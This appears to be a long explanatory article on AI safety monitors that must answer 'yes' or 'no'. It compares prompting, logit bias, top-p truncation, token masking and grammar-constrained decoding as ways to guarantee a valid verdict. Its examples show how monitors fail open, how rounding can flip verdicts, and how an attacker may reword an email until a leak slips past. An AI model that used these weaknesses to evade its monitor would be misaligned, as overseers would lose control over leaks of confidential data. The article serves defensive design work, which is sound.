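# Can restricting a monitor's output vocabulary give hard rather than probabilistic safety guarantees?

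## What would a hard guarantee about a monitor's output mean?

A monitor is a model or program that judges another system's inputs, outputs or actions and returns a verdict. Developers put monitors around large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, to catch harmful text or actions that the models' own training did not prevent. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a paper on the theoretical limits of such checks, lists the usual kinds: banned phrases, classifiers for harmful content, a second model that judges whether an output is acceptable, and, for systems that run code, a monitor that inspects each action and can stop the run. Many monitors are themselves language models, which can write any text, but their designers usually need far less, often just one of two words. How far the surrounding software can rely on a monitor restricted to those two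 words depends on whether the restriction makes every other output impossible or only improbable.

Suppose a company's AI assistant drafts and sends email. Before each message goes out, a monitor reads it and is asked whether the message leaks confidential data, with an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". Ordinary software receives the answer and holds the message back on "yes" or sends it on "no". The allowed set is the set of outputs the monitor may give, here "yes" and "no". The verdict is the answer as the software receives it.

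Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor of this kind in use on the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Before the agent runs a shell command or calls an outside service, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then outputs a single "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it. The classifier is meant to block actions such as sending internal data to outsiders. After a "yes", it reviews the same case again and reasons at length, so that fewer harmless actions stay blocked.

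### From scores to a word

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each token has its own number in the model's vocabulary, which commonly has tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the email and the question, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

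This example uses an invented vocabulary of four tokens, with invented logits for one email. The tokens "The" and "I" represent the start of replies such as "The email appears to…" or "I cannot…".

| Token | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 6 | 87.4% | 98.2% |
| no | 4 | 11.8% | 1.8% |
| The | 1 | 0.59% | 0.0045% |
| I | 0 | 0.22% | 0.0006% |

The software still has to pick one token, either by taking the one with the highest score (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, note that sampling favours the likeliest token but "could also generate any token, just with smaller chances". They add that rare tokens, though individually improbable, together make up enough of the distribution to turn up often. The usual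 remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to divide every logit by a number below one, called the temperature, before softmax. This shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens. In the example, it cuts the share outside the allowed set from 0.81% to about 0.005%, but not to zero, because e raised to any finite power is positive (rounding in computers complicates this a little).

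Greedy decoding would not pick a token with a probability of 0.59%, but it still doesn't guarantee a "yes" or "no", because it picks the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary. If "I" has the top logit for some other email, greedy decoding will return "I" for that email every time. The uncertainty is then about which emails have this result, rather than about a random draw. Greedy decoding is also less repeatable in practice than in theory. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges, models that grade other models' answers, ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero through a commercial cloud platform. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, two runs disagreed on between 0.13% and 9.7% of the verdicts in pairwise comparisons.

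### Why the instruction does not bind

A model receives the instruction "Answer only yes or no" as more input tokens. These tokens only change the logits, usually making a valid answer much more likely, and no later step checks the chosen token against the instruction. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore says that prompting techniques improve the chance of getting the right format but do not formally guarantee it.

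How often the instruction fails depends heavily on the model and the set-up. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 grade 6,920 chatbot answers and told it to reply with exactly one token, true or false, but 5% of the labels came back empty. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) required bare JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, but the small model Devstral Small 2 broke the rule by wrapping 211 of its 612 answers in formatting marks. Ayyagari could not read about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts, mostly because overlong explanations hit a length limit before the judge gave its verdict. An unusually small reasoning budget probably made that worse.

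With other judges, the parser (the code that extracts the verdict from the text) almost never fails. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that fewer than 0.01% of 486,620 calls to one judge needed a more forgiving parser. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a judge with no enforced format produced 72,620 outputs, all usable, though the parser stripped stray formatting before extracting the verdict.

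How the software handles an unusable answer matters as much as how often one occurs. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted their empty labels as "false". They also had a second judge sort refusals into three types, and they filed the 4% of its 4,065 labels that were empty under "other". When they checked the "other" group by hand, most of it looked like ordinary safety refusals. In both cases, the software's default rather than a model determined the label for an empty answer. If the email system treats an empty answer as "no" and sends the message, engineers say it fails open; if it holds the message back, it fails closed.

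### A valid verdict and a right one

Restricting a monitor's output affects whether its verdict is valid, meaning that it is in the allowed set. A valid verdict can still be wrong about whether the email leaks confidential data. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for how much a prompt's wording affects a judge's decisions, treats validity and correctness separately. It classifies the result of every call as a verdict, a refusal or a malformed output, and never converts a malformed output to the nearest label, so only verdicts can count as right or wrong.

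A monitor can give wrong verdicts in a valid format and correct verdicts in an invalid one. In one test by Usami and colleagues, the model Qwen2.5-32B compared pairs of answers and returned a valid verdict in all 204 calls; 168 were correct, 35 picked the worse answer and one declared a tie. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, only 34.17% of the 872 replies from the model MiniMax-M3 were readable as JSON, compared with 98.39% for Claude Opus 5 and 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet a looser text search found exactly one verdict in every MiniMax reply, and 70% of those verdicts matched the reference. A format check would therefore have passed all of Qwen's mistakes and rejected most of MiniMax's correct answers.

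The email monitor fails dangerously when it answers "no" to a message that carries the customer list. That verdict is wrong but valid, so the software accepts it. Anthropic's one-token filter made this kind of error on 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out.

Some general statements about AI monitors don't distinguish between whether verdicts are right and whether they are valid. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) divides guardrails into neural ones, which rely on a language model's judgement, and symbolic ones, which follow explicit rules. It argues that neural guardrails cannot guarantee that an agent never breaks a requirement, because nobody can reason formally about what a language model will do. This is a good argument against a guarantee that verdicts are right, but a much weaker one against a guarantee that they are valid, because ordinary code between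 the network's scores and the email system can apply an exact rule to whatever scores it gets.

### Hard and probabilistic guarantees

A hard guarantee here means a property that holds for every input and any model weights, provided that stated assumptions about the software and hardware are true. "Every input" includes an email that an attacker wrote to confuse the monitor. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and "any weights" covers a monitor that someone trained badly, retrained last week or tampered with. The assumptions include that the restricting code runs on every call, that it has the right token numbers for "yes" and "no", and that the machine computes as specified. The guarantee no longer applies if any assumption is false, so some doubt remains, but it concerns a short list of engineering facts that somebody can check rather than a network that nobody can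 fully inspect.

A probabilistic guarantee bounds how often a property fails under a stated distribution of inputs. An example is that fewer than one call in 10,000 returns anything but "yes" or "no" on emails like those the company sent last year. *HCC+* (2026), which certifies part of the attention mechanism inside language models, makes the same distinction. Its deterministic guarantees hold for every query within the assumed bounds, with no probability of failure, whereas probabilistic ones hold with high probability over a random draw and do not rule out failures on adversarial inputs.

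*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) includes a proof that covers both kinds of guarantee. A monitor advises another model, which is supposed to refuse when the advice is "harmful". If the decoding software forces the refusal, the arrangement is exactly as safe as blocking the request outright. If the model is only expected to comply, the extra risk is at most its rate of non-compliance, which has to be estimated from observation, with a statistical margin added.

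Testing can only give a probabilistic guarantee. If a monitor's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent calls is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/N, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For the 72,620 clean outputs above, the bound is about 41 failures per million calls. Usami and colleagues note that their own result of zero failures in 102 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million calls without a failure, all drawn from the inputs that the monitor will receive in use.

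### One in a million, a million times

Even if the email monitor does have that rate, leaving the allowed set with probability p = 0.000001 on each call, independently of every other call, it has about a 63% chance of producing at least one stray output in a million calls. Each call stays inside the set with probability 1 − p, so the chance of at least one stray output in N calls is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p, (1 − p)^N is very nearly e^(−pN). With a million calls, pN equals 1, so the chance is about 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63.

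| Calls | Chance of at least one stray output |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

If p were zero, every row would be zero, so a hard guarantee, unlike a probabilistic one, does not weaken with use. The 63% is the chance of a stray output, not of a leak. If the email system fails closed, a stray output only delays one message.

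In practice, p varies from email to email. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) covers harmful outputs, but its formula also applies to broken formats. Each query i has its own probability p_i of producing the unwanted behaviour, and the total risk is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). The paper found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest p_i. For a given average rate across a fixed set of emails, the chance of at least one failure is lowest when all the p_i are equal. A million independent calls with an average failure rate of one in a million therefore have at least a 63% chance of producing a failure. If one email always causes a failure and the other 999,999 never do, the average is the same but failure is certain.

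Small tests tend to miss that one email. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Jones and colleagues narrow the gap by extrapolating from small samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but an attacker has no reason to respect that. Someone who wants to get a confidential file past the monitor will rewrite the email until p_i is large, and the average over last year's mail doesn't protect against that.

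### Ways to restrict the output

The common methods act at different stages between the email and the verdict. Prompting puts the restriction in the input text, as the instruction to the email monitor does. A logit bias adds a finite number to the logits of chosen tokens, here "yes" and "no", which raises their probability and lowers that of the rest. A token mask sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity before the software picks a token. These tokens then have zero probability after softmax, according to *Constrained Decoding*, part of the documentation for the XGrammar software library.

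A grammar extends masking to answers longer than one token. At each step, the software recomputes which tokens may come next, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call these tokens the support set in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*. A classifier head replaces the layer that scores the whole vocabulary with one that scores only the classes. The linear probes that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* similarly turn a model's internal activations into a single score for harmfulness. The remaining method lets the model write freely and checks the text afterwards. For example, the software that Mozilla.ai documents under *WildGuard* reads yes-or-no answers from a guard model's text and fails closed when a verdict it needs is missing.

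## Can softmax or a logit bias give a token exactly zero probability?

A logit bias and a token mask both change the logits just before softmax. In exact arithmetic, only the mask can make an output impossible, because softmax gives every finite logit a probability above zero. Computers, however, often round very small probabilities to exactly zero. Whether such a zero helps the email monitor depends on what produced it.

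### Why softmax never reaches zero

Write z_i for the logit of token i and V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Softmax gives token i the probability

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_V)).

The numerator of the softmax is positive because e^x is positive for every real x. The denominator is a sum of V positive, finite numbers, so it is also positive and finite, and the quotient must be greater than zero. This holds for any email, any weights and any finite logits. A low temperature doesn't change the result, because a finite logit divided by a positive number is still finite. A finite logit bias doesn't change it either, because the sum of two finite numbers is finite.

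The same formula shows how small the probability can get. Let m be the highest logit and D = m − z_i the gap between it and token i's logit. Multiplying numerator and denominator by e^(−m) gives p_i = e^(−D)/S, where S is the sum of e^(−gap) over the whole vocabulary. The top token contributes exactly 1 to S and no token contributes more than 1, so S lies between 1 and the vocabulary size V. Therefore p_i lies between e^(−D)/V and e^(−D). In the four-token example above, the logit for "I" is 6 below the logit for "yes", which puts its probability between 0.06% and 0.25% (the exact figure was 0.22%).

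### Where computers round to zero

Software normally subtracts the top score from every score before computing softmax, because e^89 is already too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. The top token then gets e^0 = 1, and lower-scoring tokens get smaller values. If a token's score is far enough below the top, its value is too small to store and is rounded to zero.

A floating-point number consists of a sign, some significant digits and an exponent with a limited range. The 32-bit format uses 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the digits. bfloat16, which is common in AI hardware, keeps the 8 exponent bits but has only 7 for the digits, while the ordinary 16-bit float has 5 for the exponent and 10 for the digits. Each format can also represent "subnormal" numbers, which are smaller than its smallest normal value and have fewer significant digits. Some hardware and compiler settings replace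 subnormal numbers with zero to save time, which programmers call flushing.

| Format | Smallest positive value | e^x becomes zero for x below about | The same, with flushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 1.4 × 10^−45 | −104 | −87 |
| bfloat16 | 9.2 × 10^−41 | −93 | −87 |
| 16-bit float | 6.0 × 10^−8 | −17 | −10 |

The limits follow from the number formats. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is 2^−149, and anything under half of that rounds to zero, so e^x becomes zero when x is below about −103.97, the natural logarithm of 2^−150. The final division by S can also round a value just above the limit to zero.

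A token whose logit is 20 below the highest has a true probability of at most about two in a billion, which a program that computes softmax in 16-bit floats rounds to zero. This rounding is called underflow. The resulting zero is exact, but it applies only to the current email. On the next email, the same token's logit may be only 3 below the highest, or may be the highest itself. A hard guarantee has to hold for every input and any weights, so underflow can't provide one unless something else forces the gap to be large every time.

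### Top-k and top-p

Two common sampling settings give some tokens exactly zero probability by design. Top-k sampling keeps the k highest-scoring tokens and discards the rest. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for its chat interface, gives the example of a top-p of 0.1, where the model samples only from the tokens in the top 10% of the probability. After truncation, the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

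A top-p cutoff gives some tokens exactly zero probability, but which ones depends on the email. With the logits used earlier ("yes" 6, "no" 4, "The" 1, "I" 0), a top-p of 0.95 keeps "yes" and "no", which together hold 99.2% of the probability, and sets "The" and "I" to exactly zero. If another email raises the logit of "I" to 9, "I" has 94.6% of the probability, "yes" 4.7% and "no" 0.6%. The same setting then keeps "I" and "yes" and removes "no", so the monitor can't output one of its two permitted verdicts and is most likely to output the forbidden "I".

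Truncation can also remove a plausible answer when the model behaves well. In the first example, "yes" has a probability of 87.4%, so a top-p of 0.85 leaves it as the only possible answer, although the model gave "no" a probability of 12%. The zeros are exact in all these cases, but the model's own scores determine which tokens get them, whereas restricting a monitor requires the designer to choose those tokens.

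### Minus infinity, minus a billion and minus a hundred

The cleanest way for a designer to rule out "I" is to replace its logit with minus infinity. Floating-point formats have a special value for minus infinity, and e raised to it is exactly zero by definition rather than by rounding. The probability of "I" is then exactly zero in any of the number formats above, whatever its logit was before, provided at least one allowed token has a finite logit and no allowed token has an infinite or undefined one.

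Programmers often use a large negative number such as −1,000,000,000 instead of minus infinity. In exact arithmetic, a forbidden token would keep a probability of roughly one in 10^434,000,000. Every floating-point format rounds that to zero, so in ordinary use the two methods give identical outputs. The 16-bit float can't store a number that large (its limit is 65,504), and trying to do so produces either minus infinity or an error, depending on the software.

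A logit bias is much weaker. Adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any unbiased token by e^b. A bias of −100 multiplies the odds by about 3.7 × 10^−44, and a bias of +100 by about 2.7 × 10^43. Because these factors are fixed, the token's final odds still depend on its original odds.

| Intervention | Forbidden token in exact arithmetic | On a computer | If applied to every token |
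|---|---|---|---|
| Replace logit with minus infinity | zero | zero | undefined result |
| Replace logit with −10^9 | positive | zero, by rounding | all tokens equally likely |
| Bias of −100 on forbidden tokens | positive | depends on the gap | no change |
| Bias of +100 on allowed tokens | positive | depends on the gap | no change |

For a yes-or-no monitor, adding +100 to the logits of the two allowed tokens is more practical than banning the others with −100, which would need an entry for nearly every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that for some email the forbidden token "I" has a logit 15 higher than "yes". Without a bias, "I" is about three million times as likely as "yes". With +100 on "yes", its logit is 85 higher than that of "I", and the ratio of "I" to "yes" is e^−85, or about 1.2 × 10^−37. A 32-bit float can represent that as a normal number, so even a machine that flushes subnormals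 to zero stores a positive probability for "I".

Other starting positions give other results:

| "I" compared with "yes" before the bias | Odds of "I" against "yes" after +100 on "yes" | In 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 behind | 2.5 × 10^−46 | zero |
| level | 3.7 × 10^−44 | subnormal: zero only if flushed |
| 15 ahead | 1.2 × 10^−37 | positive |
| 60 ahead | 4.2 × 10^−18 | positive |
| 100 ahead | 1 | as likely as "yes" |
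| 110 ahead | 22,000 | "I" nearly always wins |

The bias gives a token exactly zero probability only if its logit was already slightly below the highest logit among the other tokens, and such tokens least need banning. In bfloat16, it also zeroes tokens whose logits were up to 7 above that, because the format's smallest positive number is larger.

A probability of 10^−37 is negligible in practice. A monitor that answered a billion emails a day for the age of the universe would have far less than one chance in a trillion of producing that "I" even once. However, the last two rows show that a bias isn't a hard guarantee, because a large enough gap between logits can overcome it. Ordinary models rarely, if ever, score a forbidden token 100 above a sensible answer, but that depends on their weights and inputs. Multiplying the weights of a model's final layer by 1,000 would preserve the ranking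 of the tokens and stretch a gap of 0.2 to 200. The biased monitor would then return "I" wherever "I" had been slightly ahead, while a bias of minus infinity would still give "I" a probability of zero.

### When every token is forbidden

Using the large negative fill instead of minus infinity becomes a problem when a bug forbids every token. This can happen when two rules conflict, such as when one permits only "yes" and "no" and another, written for a different purpose, bans both. It can also happen when truncation runs before the mask and leaves only tokens that the mask then removes.

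If every logit is minus infinity, the largest logit is too. Subtracting it from each logit is then undefined, so the computer returns NaN ("not a number"). Any sum or quotient that includes a NaN is also NaN, so every probability in the row becomes NaN. Software can test for this, and many sampling routines stop with an error when they encounter it. The email system then gets no verdict and, if it fails closed, holds the message.

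The error goes unnoticed unless the code checks for it. A program that uses greedy decoding may skip softmax and pick the largest logit in the row. If every logit is minus infinity, it will commonly return the token with the lowest ID. NaN also behaves oddly in comparisons, which can affect monitors that compare a score with a threshold.

If every logit is −1,000,000,000, subtracting the maximum makes each one zero, so each exponential is one and each token gets a probability of 1/V. The software then draws a token at random from the entire vocabulary without raising an error. With 100,000 tokens, it returns "yes" or "no" about once in 50,000 calls and a random fragment of text otherwise. A parser that accepts only the two allowed words will catch nearly all of these fragments, but one that treats everything except "yes" as permission to send will let the email through.

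Some programs add −1,000,000,000 to the old logit instead of replacing it. If every token is masked this way, the result depends on the number format. Near a billion, neighbouring 32-bit floats are 64 apart, so adding a logit of 12 or −7 changes nothing and the choice is again uniform. 64-bit floats preserve the small differences between logits, so subtracting the top score cancels the billion and restores the model's original, unmasked distribution.

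### How a bias can change the verdict

In exact arithmetic, adding the same +100 bias to "yes" and "no" doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. The ratio is still e^(z_yes − z_no), because the two biases cancel. A designer wants this because restricting the output format shouldn't change the monitor's classification of the email.

In bfloat16, adding 100 to two logits can change their relative probabilities because of rounding. The step between neighbouring numbers is 0.125 for values from 16 to 32, but 0.5 for values from 64 to 128. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 18.125 and "no" has 18.0, both of which the format can store. "Yes" then has 53% of the probability that the two share. Adding 100 to each should give 118.125 and 118.0, but 118.125 is rounded to 118.0, so the logits become equal. Sampling is now equally likely to pick either, and greedy decoding breaks the tie by an arbitrary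 rule, such as choosing the lower token number, which may well favour "no". If the output is "no", the monitor sends an email that the original logits narrowly classified as a leak.

Larger gaps can disappear too. Logits of 17.75 and 18.25 both become 118.0, which turns a 62–38 preference into an even split. The rounding can also exaggerate a difference. Logits of 18.25 and 18.375 become 118.0 and 118.5, so a 53–47 preference grows to 62–38. These errors affect only close cases, where a monitor's verdict is least settled anyway, but somebody who compares outputs with and without the bias would see verdicts flip for no visible reason.

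Software that converts the logits to 32 bits before adding the bias avoids this. Between 64 and 128, the 32-bit format has a step of less than a hundred-thousandth, so it stores 118.125 exactly. A mask or a negative bias on the forbidden tokens avoids the problem in any format, because neither changes the logits of "yes" and "no".

### OpenAI's descriptions of the effect

OpenAI lets developers bias the logits of individual tokens with a parameter called logit_bias, which takes values from −100 to 100. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the software adds the bias to the logits before sampling, and a value at or near either end of the range "should result in a ban or exclusive selection" of the token. *Create completion*, which covers an older interface for plain text, uses the same wording and suggests a bias of −100 to prevent the model from generating the token that marks the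 end of a document.

OpenAI is more cautious in its help article on the same parameter. In a version from mid-2026, it wrote that −100 "will in most cases block that token from being generated". In the current version, it writes only that −100 "strongly discourages" the tokens. If the servers simply add the bias to the logits, as OpenAI states on the reference page, the help article describes the arithmetic more accurately. "Ban" is a fair description of what a developer will observe with an ordinary model, though OpenAI writes on the reference page only that −100 "should" result in a ban and that the exact effect varies by model.

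In an example from the mid-2026 version, OpenAI tried several biases to get the word "microwave" into a recipe. A bias of 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, often failed to produce the word. A bias of 10, which multiplies them by 22,000, produced it too often, and a bias of 5, which multiplies them by 148, worked. The effect depends on the starting gap, so a model with a different gap would have needed a different bias.

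Banning a token also doesn't necessarily ban the word. OpenAI warns that even with a logit bias of −100 on the tokens for "time", with and without a leading space, the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens. Token IDs differ between models. The older version of OpenAI's article listed fixed IDs for "time", while the current one has the developer's program look them up for the chosen model. A bias map written to favour "yes" and "no" on one model may raise the probability of two unrelated tokens on another.

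### Which models accept a bias

OpenAI restricts `logit_bias` to "supported Chat Completions models" but doesn't name them in the help article. The clearest evidence of support is for GPT-4o, an ageing model family. In *Gpt4o logit_bias maximum value is too low?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers describe using a bias of −100 on GPT-4o models to suppress math formula markup. They complained that the interface had suddenly begun to reject token number 112251, with a message that the maximum was 100257. A reply suggested that the interface was applying the limit for older models with smaller vocabularies. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. The three models listed for the older text interface have probably been shut down already, since *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party list, gives their last day as September 28, 2026.

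Most of the evidence suggests that reasoning models, which write hidden working before they answer, don't accept logit_bias. In mid-2025 Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed logit_bias among the parameters these models didn't support. OpenAI tells developers using the current GPT-6 family to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons. That instruction doesn't mention logit_bias, so it doesn't show whether these models accept it.

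Even if they do, the usual set-up for a yes-or-no monitor would not work. The +100 applies at every step, so after the first "yes" it favours another one over the token that would end the answer. The designer therefore has to cap the output at one token. OpenAI counts hidden reasoning towards that cap, which leaves a reasoning model no room to reason. GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, rejects requests to switch reasoning off. OpenAI recommends that developers starting out with such models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

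Forum posts suggest a worse problem, that a server can accept a bias and then ignore it. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer comments in sample code for the now-retired chat version of GPT-5 that logit_bias works only with a temperature of 0 or 1 and a top-p of 1. A post in *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?* reports that non-default sampling settings seem to disable the bias in most cases. It also reports that the interface returns log probabilities from before the bias, so a developer can't use them to check whether the bias took effect. These are informal reports of undocumented behaviour, and OpenAI may have changed it since. But a monitor running at a temperature of 0.5 on such a server would have had no restriction beyond its prompt, and nothing in the response would have indicated this.

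### When a bias is only a strong preference

If a designer knows how far apart the logits can get, a logit bias can put a hard upper bound on the probability of a forbidden token, though the bound is above zero. Suppose that ordinary code after the network clamps every logit to between −30 and 30, then adds 100 to "yes" and "no". In the worst case, a forbidden token has a logit of 30 and the allowed ones have 70, so each forbidden token is at most e^−40 times as likely as "yes". With a vocabulary of 200,000, the total chance of an output outside the allowed set is below one in a trillion per call, for every email and any weights that produce ordinary numbers. Over a million calls, the chance of even one such output is below one in a million. However, a designer who can add the clamp can also set the forbidden logits to minus infinity, which makes their probability exactly zero.

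Designers mostly need a logit bias when they rent a model through an interface that offers nothing stricter. They can't see all the logits, clamp them, or confirm that the server adds the bias in 32-bit precision, or adds it at all. They have to treat a +100 bias as a strong preference for the chosen tokens, even though it will look like a ban on all others in almost any test they run. The email system therefore still has to check that the answer it receives is "yes" or "no".

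## Does masking tokens make every other output impossible?

Masking a token sets its probability to exactly zero, so if the answer is one token long, a mask makes every output outside the allowed set impossible. A longer answer needs a new mask at each step, because the tokens that may come next depend on the text so far. Even if every mask is correct, the answer may never finish.

### A verdict in one step

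With a mask, the email monitor works as follows:

1. The network reads the email and the question and computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Ordinary code replaces every logit except those of "yes" and "no" with minus infinity.
3. The sampler picks a token.
4. The code ends the generation and passes the token's text to the email system.

After step 2, only "yes" and "no" can have a positive probability, so sampling can't return anything else. Greedy decoding can't either, because any finite logit is higher than minus infinity. This holds for any network that gives "yes" and "no" finite logits, so the guarantee is hard rather than probabilistic.

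The remaining assumptions are that the code uses the right token IDs in step 2, uses the masked logits in step 3, and runs step 4.

### Which tokens mean "yes"

A vocabulary usually contains "yes", "Yes" and "YES" as separate tokens, along with versions that begin with a space, and the mask treats each one separately. If the designer allows only " yes" and " no" but the model would otherwise write "Yes" or "No", the verdict is still valid, but it depends on two tokens to which the model gave very little probability. The ratio of their probabilities may be a poor basis for judging the email.

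One remedy is to allow every common spelling and have the code translate each into one of the two verdicts. This works with sampling but can go wrong with greedy decoding. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 30%, "yes" 25% and "No" 40%. The spellings of "yes" total 55%, but greedy decoding picks "No" because it is the most likely single token, and the email goes out. The code can avoid this by adding up the probabilities for each verdict before comparing them, or by allowing only one spelling of each, chosen by looking at what the model writes without a mask.

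The designer also has to check that each verdict is a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Yes" and "no" nearly always are, but a label such as "exfiltration" may consist of several tokens. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) points out that the same text can also have more than one tokenization. A model could write "yes" as one token or as "y" followed by "es". A one-step mask that allows only the whole word harmlessly excludes the second option. But if a mask allows only the first token of a longer label, and another label begins with the same token, the code can't tell which one the model chose.

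### Stopping after the verdict

If the mask applies only to the first token and the model keeps writing, it can turn "No" into "Notice: this message contains the customer list". An email system that checks only whether the answer starts with "no" will then send the message.

The code can prevent this by capping the output at one token, or by applying a second mask that allows only the end-of-text token, which ends the model's answer. That token then has a probability of one, however low its logit was. Without such a mask, a model is unlikely to stop in the middle of a text. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), who generate programs one segment at a time in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, note that the probability of a stop token partway through a program is close to zero because models typically learn from complete programs.

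Their solution is to require that if a text matches the pattern, no extension of that text also matches. The code can then stop as soon as it has a match. The pattern "yes or no" meets this requirement, since "no" matches and "norway" doesn't. A pattern for whole numbers doesn't meet it, because "1", "10" and "100" all match. Code that reads a risk score from 0 to 100 therefore can't stop at the first match. Either the mask has to allow the end-of-text token alongside the digits, or the format has to mark where the number ends, for example by requiring exactly three digits.

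Because generation stops after one token, the email system receives "No" even if the model was starting to write "Notice". That output is valid, but it may be the opposite of what the full sentence would have meant. This should be rare because common words usually have their own tokens, but the mask doesn't prevent it.

### Truncate after masking

If the monitor also uses top-k sampling, the mask has to come before the truncation. Suppose the logits for one email are 9 for "The", 8 for "I", 5 for "yes" and 4 for "no", and k is 2. If truncation comes first, it keeps only "The" and "I", and the mask then forbids both, so no token is left. If the mask comes first, it leaves "yes" and "no", and truncation keeps both. With k set to 1, truncation would keep only "yes", which is still a verdict.

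Truncation after masking can remove one of the two answers but never both, because it always keeps at least the highest-scoring token. With a more typical k of 50, truncating first removes both answers only on the occasional email where neither ranks in the top 50, so a small test may well miss the problem.

The same issue arises with longer outputs. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that saves time by examining only the model's top candidates at each step. The token needed to finish the answer may not be among them, so the decoder adds tokens drawn from the grammar. The proof that the decoder always finishes depends on this addition.

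### The loop for longer answers

For an answer of several tokens, the code needs a checker, a program that keeps track of what the model has written and works out what may follow. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, set out the loop that most systems use:

1. The checker updates its state with the text so far.
2. The checker computes a mask over the whole vocabulary.
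3. The model computes its logits, and the code applies the mask to them.
4. The sampler picks a token.
5. If it is the end-of-text token, the loop stops. Otherwise, the code appends the token to the text and returns to step 1.

XGrammar's checker is an object with one function that accepts the last token and another that fills in the next mask. The model is unchanged.

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) defines which tokens the mask should allow. A text is viable if adding zero or more tokens could turn it into a valid answer. An exact mask allows a token if and only if the text with that token added is viable, and allows the end-of-text token if and only if the text is already a valid answer.

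With an exact mask and a sampler that never picks a masked token, the loop can write only viable text. The proof is by induction on the number of tokens:

- **Start.** The empty text is viable as long as the model's tokens can spell at least one valid answer.
- **Step.** Suppose the text so far is viable. Then either it is already valid, in which case the mask allows the end-of-text token, or some non-empty sequence of tokens would complete it, in which case the mask allows the first token of that sequence. Either way the sampler has something to choose from. If it chooses an ordinary token, the new text is viable by the definition of the mask.
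- **End.** If the sampler chooses the end-of-text token, the text is a valid answer, because the mask allows that token in no other case.

This argument doesn't depend on the logits, so it holds for any weights and any input. A better model may write better answers under the mask, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

An exact mask is sound, meaning it allows only tokens that keep the text viable, and complete, meaning it allows all such tokens. Either property can fail without the other. A monitor needs both, though discussions of safety tend to focus on soundness. If the allowed outputs are "yes" and "no", a mask that allows only "no" is sound but would let every email through. Testing only for malformed output would not detect this, so the designer should also check that the monitor can still return "yes".

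### Patterns

If the allowed set is a list of words or a simple pattern, the checker can be a finite automaton, which is a fixed number of states joined by labeled arrows. The checker starts in one state, follows the arrow for each character it reads, and accepts the text if it ends in a final state. An automaton that accepts only "yes" or "no" has a start state, states for "y", "ye" and "n", and a final state.

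But language models write tokens, and a token can cover several characters. Koo and colleagues at Google DeepMind solved this with standard operations on automata. They describe the vocabulary as a second machine that turns tokens into characters, then combine it with the pattern's automaton to get one whose arrows are labeled with tokens. From the start state above, a "yes" arrow leads to the final state. A "y" arrow leads to the state for "y", and an "es" arrow leads from there to the final state. At each step, the mask allows only the tokens on the arrows leaving the current state.

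The two machines are independent, so an engineer can prepare the vocabulary machine once per model and reuse it with every pattern. Koo and colleagues reported that their system compiled patterns about 7,000 times faster than an earlier system, and they proved the construction correct. They also point out that a mask can't make up for tokens missing from the vocabulary. If the pattern accepts hexadecimal numbers but the vocabulary has tokens only for the digits 0 to 9, the model can't write the numbers that need letters.

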